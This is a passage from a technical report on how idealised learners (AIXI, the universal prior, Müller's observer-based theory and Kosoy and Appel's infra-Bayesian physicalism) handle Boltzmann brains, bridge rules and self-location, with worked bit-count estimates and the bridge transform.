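Markus Müller reaches a similar conclusion by a more radical route. Müller (2019), in *Law without law*, starts from the state of an observer and doesn't assume that there is a world. An observer's state is a string, *x*, that contains everything in its memory, conscious or not, and everything it is currently observing. His one postulate is that universal induction fixes the chances of what comes next. The chance of observing *y* after *x* is

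P(*y* | *x*) = P(*xy*) / P(*x*),

where P(*x*) is, apart from a technical adjustment, the probability that a universal computer fed with coin tosses will print a string beginning with *x*. If this is 1/1,000 for *x* and 1/1,250 for *x* followed by *y*, the chance of *y* is 80 per cent.

This is the forecast of a learner with the universal prior, but Müller interprets it as a chance, not a belief. An insect walking over the edge of a table has a large chance of falling next, even if it has no beliefs.

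McQueen and Müller apply the formula to the next hundred bits that an observer receives. Some strings describe ordinary experience on Earth, and others describe what a Boltzmann brain would see if it lasted a little longer, such as high-temperature radiation and everything falling apart. The formula gives the ordinary strings a much higher total probability. The number of Boltzmann brains makes no difference, because it doesn't appear in the formula.

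McQueen and Müller's intuitive explanation is that noise can't be compressed. The shortest description of a hundred bits of thermal noise is a list of all hundred, so any particular noisy future is very improbable. This isn't quite enough, since there are nearly 2^100 noisy futures and their combined probability might be large. They acknowledge that the exact argument is different and depends on whether a short program makes both the past and the future typical.

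We can estimate the total with such a program, which follows the ordinary pattern for *N* bits and then tosses coins. The program has to specify *N*. If the observer's state contains 10^15 bits, and that number has no shorter description, specifying it takes about 50 bits. The odds against a switch to noise at this moment are then about 10^15 to one. These odds are reassuring but far less extreme than the odds against any particular noisy future. Nearly 2^100 (about 10^30) noisy futures share the total probability, so the odds against each are about 10^45 to one.

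Müller also proves that a world reappears in the theory. McQueen and Müller describe the result using a computable world and a computable pointer, which is much like a bridge rule and follows one string inside that world. If the shortest program that computes the world and pointer has length *K*, then with probability at least 2^−*K* an observer's chances approach those that the world and pointer would give. Simple worlds with simple pointers are therefore the most likely to appear.

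McQueen and Müller disagree, and they wrote their paper together as an adversarial collaboration. Müller holds that you are not located in any brain. In his view, your state appears in both ordinary brains and Boltzmann brains, and asking which one you are is like asking whether the number five is the fingers on your left hand or your right. McQueen believes in an external world and thinks Müller's proposal fails.

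One of his objections is about what *x* contains. Müller needs *x* to include unconscious information, because otherwise the formula couldn't predict that a person in dreamless sleep will wake up. But a Boltzmann brain is surrounded by heat and chaos, and the outer layers of its cortex may already carry traces of them. If *x* includes those traces, its natural continuation is disintegration, so the formula should predict that.

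Müller replies that nearly all the Boltzmann brains in a given state carry no information about their surroundings. A fluctuation that produced both a brain and a matching record of its environment would need a larger drop in entropy, so it would be much rarer. He accepts that there can be states whose unconscious part leads to a surprise, and says that any physical theory with observers allows them. His reply seems right for a brain still in the same state as an ordinary observer. But it means that the formula protects you only if your full state is ordinary, and you can't check the unconscious part by introspection.

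McQueen also asks what these chances are chances *of*. If a self jumps from one state to the next, there must be a definite number of selves, and we could start counting them again. If a self is only a bundle of connected states, something has to connect them, and McQueen thinks this requires a shared physical world. Müller answers that the theory makes its predictions without defining a self, as working physicists use quantum theory without defining a measurement. Someone who rejects this answer can still use the same formula as a rule for belief, which is all a Cartesian learner does with it.

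### Learners that treat every possibility alike

Ebtekar and colleagues argue in an appendix that a learner spreading its credence evenly over all possibilities ends up reasoning like a Boltzmann brain, even in a universe without any. They conclude that the problem has little to do with how many Boltzmann brains exist. They make the argument in four stages and give the learner more help at each one.

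1. **The learner knows nothing.** It gives equal credence to every possible sequence of observations. Whatever it has seen, all continuations remain equally likely, so it should expect any apparent order to dissolve at once. Elsewhere in the paper, the authors illustrate the difficulty with a function on the numbers 0 to 18 that returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. It is tempting to predict that it returns 0 for 0. But about 15 quintillion functions fit the data and return 0, and exactly as many return each of the other 18 values.
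2. **The learner knows the laws of physics.** It gives equal credence to every possible state of the universe, which amounts to believing that the universe is in equilibrium. The laws leave that belief unchanged as time passes, however orderly the universe really is.
3. **The learner can choose the laws.** It may pick any laws that never reduce total entropy. Even so, it can't learn anything by looking.
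4. **The learner also has some memory in a known state.** It starts with 1 GB of memory whose contents it knows, most of them zeros, and gives equal credence to every state of everything else.

The third stage is the least obvious, but an example with a one-bit memory and a one-bit environment shows why it works. There are four joint states, each with a probability of 1/4. To record the environment, the learner has to overwrite its memory, so that both 00 and 10 become 00, and both 01 and 11 become 11 (the memory bit comes first). This merges pairs of states and so reduces entropy, which the laws forbid. The permitted operations only shuffle the four states, so each still has a probability of 1/4 afterward, and the memory contains no information about the environment.

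If the memory is known to start at 0, the problem disappears. The two possible states, 00 and 01, become 00 and 11 without merging, and the memory now matches the environment. The learner in the fourth stage can measure this way, but each measurement uses up some of the memory whose state it knows.

After one gigabyte of data (8 billion bits, or about four and a half minutes of output from the idealised camera), the learner's credences are still within 1 GB of equilibrium. Ebtekar and colleagues put this gap at less than 10^−13 joules per kelvin, which at room temperature corresponds to enough work to lift a microgram speck of dust by about two millimetres. The learner can hold a detailed recording of a room without ever becoming confident that the room exists, because the least surprising explanation of the recording is always the smallest fluctuation that could have produced it.

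A learner with the universal prior would do much better with the same recording. A program that describes a room predicts the next image, while a program that describes a fluctuation has to list the fluctuation's bits one by one.

The appendix makes a good case that a learner needs some initial preference among hypotheses, but it doesn't show that the preference has to be for short programs. Many physicists and philosophers avoid the sceptical conclusion by assuming the past hypothesis, which says that the universe began in a state of very low entropy. That assumption is also a preference that comes before the data. The authors think the universal prior is easier to justify because it applies to the observations a learner actually has.

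McQueen and Müller's conclusion also depends on having a lot of data. Ebtekar and colleagues note that choosing a suitable programming language can make a universal prior assign arbitrary probabilities to strings of any fixed length. Such a choice could make disintegration the best forecast for a particular observer right now. McQueen and Müller deal with this by making only claims that hold whichever universal language is chosen, and these are mostly about long strings.

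### The disagreement with Wolpert and colleagues

In *Disentangling Boltzmann brains, the time-asymmetry of memory, and the second law*, Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst (2025) treat the universe's entropy as a random process that behaves the same way forwards and backwards in time. Calculating its likely course requires specifying the entropy at one or more moments, and the process itself doesn't determine which moments to use.

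If we specify only that entropy is low today, it was probably higher yesterday and will probably be higher tomorrow, which makes our records a fluctuation and us Boltzmann brains. If we specify instead that entropy was low at the Big Bang, it has probably been rising since, as the second law of thermodynamics requires. Wolpert and colleagues add a deliberately odd case that specifies only its value in the year 1000 CE. Entropy would then probably have been higher both before and after that year, so records of anything earlier would be suspect. The three choices are formally alike, since each relies on a single moment, and Wolpert and colleagues think we can't use physics to choose among them.

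Wolpert and colleagues also find the usual argument for Boltzmann brains circular. The argument relies on the laws of physics, which we know from records of experiments. If those records are reliable, we aren't Boltzmann brains, and if they aren't, we have no reason to believe the laws. They say this undermines one argument for the conclusion but doesn't show that the conclusion is false.

Ebtekar and colleagues think that the circle misses the deeper problem. They argue that giving a learner the correct laws shouldn't make it any worse off, yet the learner in their second stage still can't infer anything about its surroundings. This is a fair point about a learner whose knowledge we stipulate, but it doesn't answer Wolpert and colleagues, who criticise an argument about people who had to discover the laws.

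The other dispute is about what to assume instead. Ebtekar and colleagues read the earlier paper as effectively proposing a prior that fixes rough information about two moments, the Big Bang and the present, and is otherwise as uncertain as possible. They object that we can't directly observe either moment, and that scientists should infer such facts from their observations by something close to universal induction. Wolpert and colleagues, however, write that they argue neither for nor against the Boltzmann brain hypothesis, and that the choice of moments must come from Bayesian reasoning with some prior over the possible laws. Both groups agree that physics doesn't supply the prior, but only Ebtekar and colleagues defend a particular one.

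The choice of prior doesn't change how many observers turn out to be wrong. If a trillion Boltzmann brains and one ordinary observer share the same state and use universal induction, they all predict an ordinary next second, and the trillion brains are mistaken. Müller compares the mistaken observers to lottery winners, whose experience doesn't show that winning was likely. But few people who buy a ticket win, whereas here almost every observer gets the supposedly improbable result. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that cosmologists have no reason to judge a model by how many Boltzmann brains it contains. A cosmologist who thinks that most observers in a good theory should be right about what happens next will still want to count them.

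## Whether the indifference is a fault in the prior

Dust clumps have almost no influence on what a learner with the universal prior predicts. Kosoy and Appel could accept this and still object to the prior, because their remark about robots and dust is part of a broader complaint. They think the learner has lost the benefit of Occam's razor, and they give other examples of strange reasoning that don't involve dust.

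### The argument from Occam's razor

Speaking on AXRP to Filan, in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy asked, "Why is our simplicity bias even going to work?" The argument behind her question has four steps:

1. We favour short programs because we expect the world to follow simple laws.
2. A Cartesian learner's hypothesis has to include a bridge rule, and the correct bridge rule is long, probably longer than the laws.
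3. The correct hypothesis is therefore long, however simple the laws are.
4. So a prior that favours short programs doesn't use the simplicity that was our reason for adopting it.

The last step doesn't follow. Suppose two theories of physics work with the same 20,000-bit bridge rule, and one theory is 100 bits shorter than the other. The shorter one starts with 2^100 times the weight, as it would if the bridge rule took no bits, so the learner prefers simpler laws just as strongly. The bridge rule does put both theories further behind programs that describe no world, such as the noise program, so the learner needs more data to make up the difference.

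The first step is also optional. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any prior can be described as a preference for simplicity, since someone can always design a code that gives the most likely strings the shortest codewords. They instead defend the universal prior using the guarantee described earlier, which keeps the learner's total penalty close to that of any accessible predictor, meaning one that can be obtained with a short instruction. They put less weight on bounds like Solomonoff's, because the process behind the data could be arbitrarily complex.

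Someone who adopts the prior for this reason never assumed that the world has simple laws, so a long bridge rule is not a problem for them. The argument is stronger against people who present the prior as a precise version of the physicist's Occam's razor, as Hutter does.

### A towel over the camera

In Kosoy's next example, someone throws a towel over a robot's camera, and every pixel goes black for the first time. Until then, the hypothesis that the laws of physics never change has made the same predictions as one in which the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, takes a new value once every pixel is black. Filan added that the new value could even be a simpler number.

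A physicist would dismiss the second hypothesis because nothing in physics singles out this camera. But a Cartesian learner's program already computes the pixels, so checking whether they are all black takes very little extra code.

The following estimate of the effect's size uses this report's own figures. Suppose the check and the instruction to change course together take 20 bits. All the hypotheses that add this exception to ordinary physics then have, between them, at most a millionth of the weight of ordinary physics, whatever they predict after the pixels go black. A theory that described the same event in purely physical terms would have to locate the camera and define its pixels, which took about 1,300 bits for the idealised robot. The Cartesian learner therefore gives the exception about 2^1,300 times the weight it would have if it had to be described physically.

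This is a real bias towards the observer, but a credence of one in a million is still small. Kosoy and Appel write that such a learner would be highly uncertain about what follows an event that is simple to describe in terms of observations. On these figures, the learner would be that uncertain only if the check took a handful of bits. If rewards range from 0 to 1, a hypothesis with a credence of one in a million changes the expected reward of any action by at most a millionth. The learner also finds out from the first towel whether this exception holds, though not whether one for "the second time every pixel goes black" does.

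No amount of data rules out every exception of this kind. Ebtekar and colleagues give an example based on a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Designers train an AI system on safe responses under a condition that holds throughout training but fails later. We can define "saferous" as "safe while the condition holds, dangerous otherwise". The training examples fit "saferous" exactly as well as "safe".

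A learner that described the world from outside would have the same difficulty with different exceptions. For example, the hypothesis "The laws change when the universe is 20 billion years old" is short in physical terms and agrees with all the data so far. So the towel is evidence that a Cartesian prior gives short descriptions to the wrong exceptions, but every prior gives short descriptions to some exceptions. A little doubt about untried situations may even be useful. Ebtekar and colleagues mention two proposals for keeping very capable agents away from dangerous new actions, and both rely on the uncertainty that even an ideal learner must keep about its environment.

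Kosoy and Appel also object that a hypothetical world gets extra weight if its bridge rule is simpler than ours, even when its physics is no better.

### Where the learner came from

Evolution explains why we exist, and we count that in its favour. We then use the theory for other purposes, such as predicting that heavy use of antibiotics will make bacteria resistant. Kosoy and Appel think that to a Cartesian learner, the question of where it came from is meaningless, so it can't favour a theory for explaining its existence and then use that theory for other purposes.

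That goes too far, because Hutter's program *q* computes the universe from the Big Bang onwards, including whatever led to the robot, and it predicts the fossils and resistant bacteria that the camera will record. The prior even gives more weight to programs that account well for the past. A program that starts when someone switches the robot on has to list the state of the robot's surroundings at that moment, while one that starts earlier can compute much of that state from simpler beginnings.

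The learner can also respond, indirectly, to how likely a theory makes the learner's existence. Suppose a robot almost certainly ends up at a particular place and time under theory A, but has only a one-in-a-million chance of doing so under theory B. (This example is original to this report.) Both theories make the same predictions about what the robot would see. A bridge rule that reads that place and time almost always yields camera images under A, but usually yields something else, such as dust, under B. Once the learner has received a few unmistakable camera images, A has gained about 20 bits on B.

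But this depends on how the pointer works. If it specifies "the first robot to form, wherever that is", and both theories make it nearly certain that a robot forms somewhere, the 20 bits disappear. It's odd that the support for a theory of origins depends on how a pointer is worded. Kosoy and Appel are right that the learner has no general way to determine which worlds would be likely to contain it.

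### A learner that cannot turn into dust

Bensinger had earlier made a related complaint about AIXI. He imagines that someone builds it and lets it design its own experiments, and that it drops an anvil on its head to see what happens. All its hypotheses predict what it will observe next, and none predicts that it will stop observing. A learner of this type starts out undecided about whether it is dust, yet Bensinger notes that it can't consider the possibility that a cloud of dust will replace the hardware it runs on.

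One repair is to include programs that stop, as Ebtekar and colleagues' version of the prior already does. In their version, a predictor's probabilities for 0 and 1 may add up to less than one, because a program may stop producing output. We could read the missing probability as the learner's credence that its data will end. Bensinger answers this sort of repair by arguing that the learner would never give an ending much credence, because an instruction to stop takes extra bits and the learner has no experience of endings to offset them.

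The robot hypothesis can also represent the anvil in a way that Bensinger's example leaves out. Its physics program computes the anvil falling and crushing the memory chip, and its bridge rule keeps reading whatever remains. The learner can therefore predict that something drastic will happen to its data.

Unfortunately, the learner is predicting bits decoded from a wrecked chip. Two decoders that read every charge in a working chip the same way can still read a crushed chip differently. For example, one might print zeros forever while the other prints the code for a high reward. Data from before the accident can't distinguish them unless the learner has seen similar damage, and after the accident the learner no longer exists to be corrected. In the proof that limits a learner's mistakes, this would count as a single mistake.

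The anvil case seems the most serious, because a robot might really face that decision and the trouble comes directly from the freedom in the bridge rule. It requires only ordinary physics and a badly chosen decoder, whereas the towel does harm only if the laws of physics change in a bizarre way.

### Why location has to cost something

A defence of the prior can start from Solomonoff's bound on the learner's total error. Even a very long bridge rule raises that bound by only a fixed amount, however long the learner runs.

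Hutter also gives a positive reason for counting the information needed to locate the observer. One of his examples is the physicist Lee Smolin's proposal that every black hole gives rise to new universes with quite different properties. The proposal explains why a universe like ours exists, but it predicts little until someone specifies which universe is ours.

The standard theory of particle physics has about twenty measured constants. Suppose each takes 30 bits, so that stating them all takes about 600. A theory on which every combination of values occurs somewhere doesn't have to state them, but its pointer has to select a universe with the right values, which also takes about 600 bits. If we didn't count the pointer's bits, the second theory would have a 600-bit advantage over the first without predicting any of the constants.

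Hutter describes the history of astronomy in similar terms. A young child thinks it is the centre of the world, at coordinates (0, 0, 0). Later it learns that it is one person among billions, on one of eight planets, near one of a great many stars. Each step leaves a new unanswered question, such as why it is this person or why it lives on this planet, and adds a few bits to the description of its location. The larger theories were still worth adopting because they predicted so much more.

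The decoder's length has to count too, since otherwise the decoder could contain the data. So Kosoy and Appel can't solve their problem by leaving bridge rules out of the total length. But Hutter's argument supports a penalty for specifying location, and it doesn't require the penalty to be the same for a robot and a clump of dust. A prior with a smaller penalty for robots would let us test large theories just as well, provided it still penalized picking out one universe or one robot among many.

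Another defence is that a prior is a starting point for forecasts, which the dust barely affects, and doesn't have to be a plausible set of beliefs about oneself. We find it absurd to wonder whether we are dust, but we have never been learners with no information. Ebtekar and colleagues treat evolution as a kind of learning that has gone on for billions of years, so each generation starts life with information that natural selection has built into its genes.

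They add that even evolution needs a bias to start from. They turn the earlier puzzle about functions on the numbers 0 to 18 into a toy model, in which each creature computes one such function and survives a day only if it returns that day's number unchanged. If the original population contained every function in equal amounts, only one in 19 of the creatures that survive the numbers 4, 8 and 11 also survives a new number. If simple functions were more common at the start, the survivors do better. The universal prior has this kind of bias even though it is indifferent between a robot and a clump.

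This defence works well for forecasts that later data can correct. It is less convincing for the towel, where the prior largely determines what the learner expects the first time, and it fails for the anvil, where the learner has no later chance to correct its forecast.

### Giving the learner its own specifications

A designer could give a robot some of the advantage that evolution gives an animal, by supplying information about its body in advance. One way to do this is the oracle version of the universal prior, which is how Ebtekar and colleagues formalise the learner, mentioned earlier, that can look things up. Every program can read a second tape, the oracle, which holds whatever the learner already has, such as its files, its software and its own code. Reading the oracle adds nothing to a program's length except the bits needed to specify where to look. If *q* is the content of the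 oracle, the learner gives a string *x* the probability

*M*^*q*(*x*) = the chance that a program made of coin tosses, with access to *q*, prints something that begins with *x*.

With an oracle full of zeros, this is the ordinary universal prior.

Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate the idea with the text of *Hamlet*. Someone with no resources has to write out the whole play to specify it. Someone with the right software can use a compressed file, and someone with an internet connection can use a one-line download command. Someone who knows the play by heart needs only the words "Text of Hamlet".

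A large oracle isn't necessarily useful. A library of every possible 410-page book contains *Hamlet*, but specifying where generally takes about as much information as writing out the play, unless the play is somewhere easy to describe. Hutter's string of counting numbers has the same defect.

Their main theorem covers this version of the learner. The learner's total penalty exceeds that of any rival predictor with code *p* by at most a constant plus the information that *p* contains about the data and *q* does not. They measure this information as the number of bits that *p* saves in describing the data when *q* is already available. A rival whose code contains next week's data can therefore win by a large margin. But by a second theorem, no short program can be expected to produce much information of this sort, even using random numbers. So a designer can build in what she knows about the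 data, but she can't invent knowledge of data that nobody has seen.

If the oracle's content is finite, this learner is the same as an ordinary one that uses a different programming language with the content built in. So giving a robot its own specifications amounts to choosing a language in which robots like it are easy to describe. The language reflects information that the learner has, so the choice isn't arbitrary, though it may look like rigging the prior.

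Ebtekar and colleagues don't discuss dust, so the application below is this report's own. It starts with the two rules tied in length. The idealised robot's bridge rule took 1,326 bits (rounded to 1,300 earlier), and the dust rule takes the same number if its instructions are 176 bits longer than the robot's. The designers then store a file containing the layout of the memory chip, the interval between frames, the charge that counts as a 1, and a routine for reading such a chip from the output of the physics program. The file's address takes 40 bits, and connecting the routine to the physics takes 60.

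| Part of the bridge rule | Robot without the file | Robot with the file | Dust in deep space, with or without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer | 346 bits | 346 bits | 346 bits |
| Numbers in the decoder | 180 bits | 118 bits | 4 bits |
| Instructions | 800 bits | 100 bits | 976 bits |
| Total | 1,326 bits | 564 bits | 1,326 bits |

The remaining 118 bits give the position and angle of the memory array and the moment the first frame starts. A specification sheet can't supply these bits because they differ between robots.

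The robot's rule is now 762 bits shorter than the dust rule. Even if every cubic centimetre and every starting second had a dust rule of that length, the robot would outweigh all of them combined by 416 bits. This advantage depends on the assumed tie. A cruder dust decoder, which only compares the two halves of its cell, might need only 200 bits of instructions. Its rule would take about 546 bits, slightly fewer than the robot's.

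The file could also shorten the pointer. Instead of using coordinates, a program could search the universe for matter arranged like the chip in the file. Finding the chip also settles its position, its angle and when it starts recording. If the search takes 200 bits of instructions and the factory made a million of these chips, which adds 20 bits for a serial number, the robot's whole rule comes to about 320 bits. The crude dust rule is then much longer than the robot's.

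The file doesn't help with a clump in deep space, but it does help with dust on the robot's own casing, since a program can find the chip and then search a few centimetres away. A larger oracle, such as the snapshot of the whole World Wide Web that Ebtekar and colleagues suggest, would help with dust everywhere because it would contain plenty of code for sorting and measuring grains.

The file's 762-bit saving makes little difference to forecasts. With physics at 16,000 bits, the file shortens the complete robot hypothesis from 17,326 bits to 16,564, so the learner needs only about 4 per cent less evidence to overtake the noise program. The saving would be much larger for the 100,000-bit decoder considered earlier.

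The file doesn't help with the towel, because the exception for black pixels still takes about 20 bits. The file even makes the exception easier to state in physical terms, because a law that mentions this particular camera no longer needs 1,300 bits to describe the camera.

The designers could add a note that a crushed chip earns no reward, but this helps only a little with the anvil problem because they would have to foresee every kind of damage. Bensinger likewise objects that a Cartesian learner protected by hand will avoid only the dangers its programmers thought of.

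The designers also had to get their information from somewhere. Ebtekar and colleagues trace it back from the engineer to her education and genes, and then to the chemistry in which life began. They argue that past success can't justify the first bias in this chain, because working out which biases succeed is a learning problem that needs its own bias. An oracle can explain why this robot starts out favouring robots, but something earlier in the chain had to start without an oracle.

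The learner doesn't know that the file is about its own hardware, because the oracle is only a string that programs may read. Storing the specifications of ten robots shortens the hypotheses about all ten, and storing the wrong specification shortens the wrong hypothesis. Data from the camera can correct this, but the learner can't use them to find out which machine is running its program, because a bridge rule specifies only where observations come from and what actions affect.

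## A learner that looks for its own program in the world

Kosoy and Appel's alternative is a physicalist learner. Its hypotheses describe the world from outside, without giving any camera a special role. The learner searches each hypothesis for its own source code, or, as Kosoy put it on AXRP, for "where inside this universe this source code is running". If a world runs the code on certain inputs, the learner should expect to see those inputs there.

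### Hypotheses about physics and programs

One half of a physicalist hypothesis is about physics and contains a set Φ of possible states, or whole histories, of the universe. Each hypothesis can have its own Φ, so one can describe atoms while another describes tables and chairs.

The other half is about the outputs of programs. Kosoy and Appel take a finite list of programs and consider every way of assigning outputs to them. Each assignment is a computational universe, and Γ is the set of all of them. Three programs that each output 0 or 1 give eight computational universes. Only one is mathematically correct, but a learner that hasn't worked out the outputs can't tell which. (Some programs never produce an output. The formalism gives them one anyway, which does no harm because the learner never gets any evidence about it.)

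The hypothesis also links physical facts to mathematical ones. When a laptop runs a program and displays the result, the learner expects the number on the screen (a physical fact) to match the program's output (a mathematical fact).

The learner's own source code, *G*, is on the list. *G* takes a history of observations and past actions and returns the next action, so each history *h* gives a program *G*(*h*). In Kosoy's example, *h* ends with the sight of a red room, and *G*(*h*) outputs which hand to raise. The learner compares how the physical world would look if *G*(*h*) output "left" and if it output "right". If the two differ, that world runs *G* with a red room as input, so the hypothesis predicts that the learner will see a red room.

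This comparison replaces the bridge rule. Like Chalmers's condition on implementation, it depends on what would have happened otherwise, so a table of correspondences made after the fact isn't enough.

### Beliefs as sets of probabilities

To make the comparison, the learner has to treat both outputs as possible, even if one is mathematically impossible. Kosoy and Appel represent the learner's uncertainty with a set of probability distributions, much as Weatherson did for Al and his duplicate. The learner judges each option by the distribution in the set that makes that option look worst.

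Suppose the learner has no idea whether a program outputs 0 or 1, so its set includes every probability from 0 to 100 per cent. A bet on 1 loses £10 if the output is 0, while a hedge costs £4 whatever happens. The learner takes the hedge because its worst case is a loss of £4 rather than £10.

Kosoy developed this approach, called infra-Bayesianism, for learners in worlds that none of their hypotheses describes completely. A learner that is part of the world is always in that position, because it can't contain a full description of something larger than itself.

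### The bridge transform

The bridge transform is the mathematical operation that identifies which programs a world runs. It starts with a hypothesis about pairs (*y*, *x*), where *y* is a computational universe and *x* is a physical state. It adds a third item, α, the set of computational universes that the physical facts do not rule out.

With a single program that outputs 0 or 1, there are two kinds of α. If α contains only the actual output, physics determines the output and the program counts as running. If α contains both outputs, physics does not determine the output and the program counts as idle.

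The transform allows a way of adding α only if the result still fits the original hypothesis after any change to the program outputs that keeps them within α. If physics really leaves an output open, changing that output shouldn't contradict the hypothesis's claims about physics.

In symbols, let Θ be the hypothesis and θ a measure that spreads probability over triples (*y*, α, *x*). Then θ belongs to the bridge transform, Br(Θ), if it meets two conditions:

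1. Every triple with positive probability has *y* ∈ α.
2. For every function *s* from Γ to Γ, pr[χ · *s*∗θ] ∈ Θ.

Here *s*∗ replaces each *y* with *s*(*y*), χ deletes the triples in which the new output lies outside α, and pr discards α, which leaves a measure over pairs. Deleting triples can leave a measure that totals less than one, so the sets in this formalism include such measures.

Kosoy and Appel justify the definition mostly by the mathematical properties that follow from it. They write that this intuition about changing outputs didn't originally lead them to the definition.

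### One program with two outputs

Their Proposition 2.6 covers the simplest case, in which there is one program and the learner has no idea what it outputs. Let *P*₀ be the probability distribution over physical states if the output is 0, and *P*₁ the distribution if it is 1. The total variation distance between them, *d*, is the amount of probability we would have to move to turn one into the other. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no state in common. According to the proposition,

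highest probability that the program is idle = 1 − *d*.

We can show that the probability can't be higher. In the idle part of θ, α contains both outputs, so we may set every output there to 0. The result has to fit the hypothesis, so the idle part can't give any physical state more probability than *P*₀ does. If we set every output to 1 instead, it can't exceed *P*₁ either. So the idle part can give each state at most the smaller of the two probabilities, and these smaller values add up to 1 − *d*.

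The table applies the formula to three invented cases. In each, the physical state has two possible values.

| Physical state | Chance if output is 0 | Chance if output is 1 | Distance *d* | Program is running with probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A robot's memory cell is charged | 0% | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| A faulty memory cell is charged | 35% | 65% | 0.3 | at least 0.3 |
| One dust grain is left of another | 50% | 50% | 0 | at least 0 |

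The world certainly runs the program, because the working memory cell always reveals the output. The grains reveal nothing, so they are no evidence that anything is running it.

The faulty cell behaves like one that copies the output 30 per cent of the time and tosses a fair coin the other 70 per cent. If the output is 1, the chance of a charge is 30 + 35 = 65 per cent. If the output is 0, only the coin can produce a charge, so the chance is 35 per cent. The coin contributes the same amount for both outputs, so we can assign a probability of at most 0.7 to the program being idle.

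When the learner has several hypotheses, Kosoy and Appel transform each one separately, then average the results using the prior weights. To see why the order matters, suppose the cell stores the program's output on one hypothesis and the opposite of the output on another. The cell reveals the output on either hypothesis. But if we average the two first, the cell has a 50 per cent chance of being charged whatever the output is, and *d* falls to 0.

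### Why a single probability is not enough

The transform breaks down if the learner has one precise probability for each output. Take the two dust grains, and suppose the learner is exactly 50 per cent confident that the output is 0. If θ included an idle part, we could set all the outputs in it to 0 or all of them to 1. At least one of these changes would push the probability of some output above 50 per cent, which contradicts the hypothesis. So there can be no idle part, and the program counts as running even though the grains have nothing to do with it. (Measures that add up to less than one are an exception.)

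With complete uncertainty, the problem disappears, because the learner's set already includes every probability that such a change could produce.

Knowing the answer to a computation has the same effect as having a precise probability. Kosoy notes that if you ask whether the universe is running 2 + 2, the answer is always yes. A learner that is certain of the sum considers no alternative, so every physical state counts as determining it. So the learner can find itself only if it is uncertain about what it will do.

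### Is the dust gone?

A Cartesian learner could locate itself in a dust clump because a bridge rule with enough bits could decode observations from any clump. The transform has no decoder. It tests whether the physical state depends on the output of *G*, and the state of a clump that the robot never affects does not depend on that output.

The dust isn't strictly ruled out, though. For the dust grains, the probability that the program is running can be anything from 0 to 1, because the transform can show that a world runs a program but never that it doesn't. According to Kosoy, this is because any description of the world might be a coarse version of a finer one. A hypothesis that records only a clump's mass could leave out grain positions that depend on the program's output. A description of the grains could also leave out electrons, or something smaller that nobody has discovered.

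The learner still ignores the dust because it plans for the worst case. In Kosoy and Appel's theory, running more programs never makes an outcome worse, so the worst case is always the one in which the world runs as few programs as possible. For an unaffected clump, the fewest possible is none, so the learner acts as if the clump runs no programs.

The transform also doesn't identify *where* the world runs *G*. A robot's movements eventually affect dust as well as its own memory. By this report's estimate, if a robot moves a one-kilogram arm a metre closer to a grain drifting freely a kilometre away, and holds it there for a day, gravity shifts the grain by about half a nanometre. In a hypothesis with exact positions, *G*'s output can then be read from the grain's position as surely as from the memory chip. If the grain's position is uncertain by a micrometre, *d* for the grain is only about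 0.0002. But the transform uses the whole physical state, and the chip already settles the output, so the grain makes no difference.

A physicalist learner asks only whether the world runs *G* on a given history, so it doesn't choose between the robot and the dust within a single world. Kosoy accepts that the number of copies doesn't matter either, and she doubts that we can define it. Two servers running an AI in separate rooms look like two copies, but it is less clear how many there are if the servers stand side by side, or if a single computer calculates every byte twice to guard against errors. Because the learner doesn't count clumps, the odds of 10^39 to one that came from counting them never arise.

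### False memories and universes that run everything

Someone could run *G* on an invented history, so the learner has to decide which runs its choices should cover. Under Kosoy and Appel's rule, the learner takes responsibility for its action on a history only if the world also ran *G* on every earlier stage of that history and the remembered actions are ones the learner would have taken. Without such a rule, the learner couldn't trust its memory, so it couldn't learn. Kosoy and Appel call this part of the theory tentative.

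Kosoy and Appel don't apply the rule to Boltzmann brains, but it seems to exclude a lone Boltzmann brain, because nothing ran the earlier stages that the brain remembers. The rule is less useful in a universe so large that chance fluctuations run every stage of every history somewhere.

Kosoy and Appel have a separate answer for worlds that contain too many copies of the learner. If everything happens in such a world whatever the learner does, the hypothesis describing that world has little influence on its choice of policy. For the same reason, dust hypotheses on which a Cartesian learner's actions had no effect did not influence its decisions.

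### Could the bridge rule come back?

Kosoy and Appel conclude that physicalist hypotheses need no bridge rules, and so no bits to specify them. This is the most important claim for the dust puzzle, and it depends on how a hypothesis comes to contain the link between programs and physics. Filan asked Kosoy whether someone has to specify which physical situations count as which programs. She answered that the prior starts uninformative ("anything goes") and that evidence narrows down the links.

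If a hypothesis has to spell out each link in code, the earlier problem returns. To tie the output of *G* to a motor, the hypothesis must specify where the motor is and which signal means "left". Tying the output to a dust grain requires the same kind of specification. These specifications are pointers and decoders, and nothing in the definition of the transform makes the robot's version shorter.

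The link adds no bits to the learner's hypothesis if it follows from mathematics, though the learner might need a huge amount of computation to discover it. A program that simulates our physics also simulates a chip that executes *G*, so "*G*(*h*) is left" and "the simulated arm goes left" must be either both true or both false. No such connection exists for a clump that the robot never affects. In one of Kosoy and Appel's constructions, the learner influences the world only through the mathematical relation between *G* and the program for the laws of physics.

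The second reading would remove the indifference rather than just shift it elsewhere, as the first would. Deciding between them would require a definite prior over physicalist hypotheses, which the 2021 post lists as a task for future research. On AXRP, Kosoy said that constructing one shouldn't be hard.

Kosoy and Appel also show how to translate a Cartesian hypothesis into physicalist form by treating the learner's possible histories of actions and observations as the physical states. Under certain conditions, the translated hypothesis gives every policy the same expected loss as the original. They present this as a check that the theory handles ordinary cases correctly, but the translation should work equally well for a dust hypothesis. The translated hypothesis is longer than the original because it has to include the source code of *G*. If *G* takes a million bits, a translated dust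 hypothesis starts with at most about 2^−1,000,000 of the total weight.

The same penalty applies in the other direction. To reason like a physicalist, a Cartesian learner would need to include its own source code in its hypothesis, and AIXI has no finite source code. Kosoy later qualified this, suggesting that a Cartesian learner might discover physicalism by itself if it can run experiments on an external computer, because that computer may be able to run a short version of the learner's code.

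### What the theory assumes and what it proves

A physicalist learner has to know its own source code. Kosoy regards this as a mild assumption, because a programming trick called quining lets a program reproduce its own text. But the assumption rules out an ideal learner like AIXI, so there is no obvious physicalist version of AIXI to use as a gold standard.

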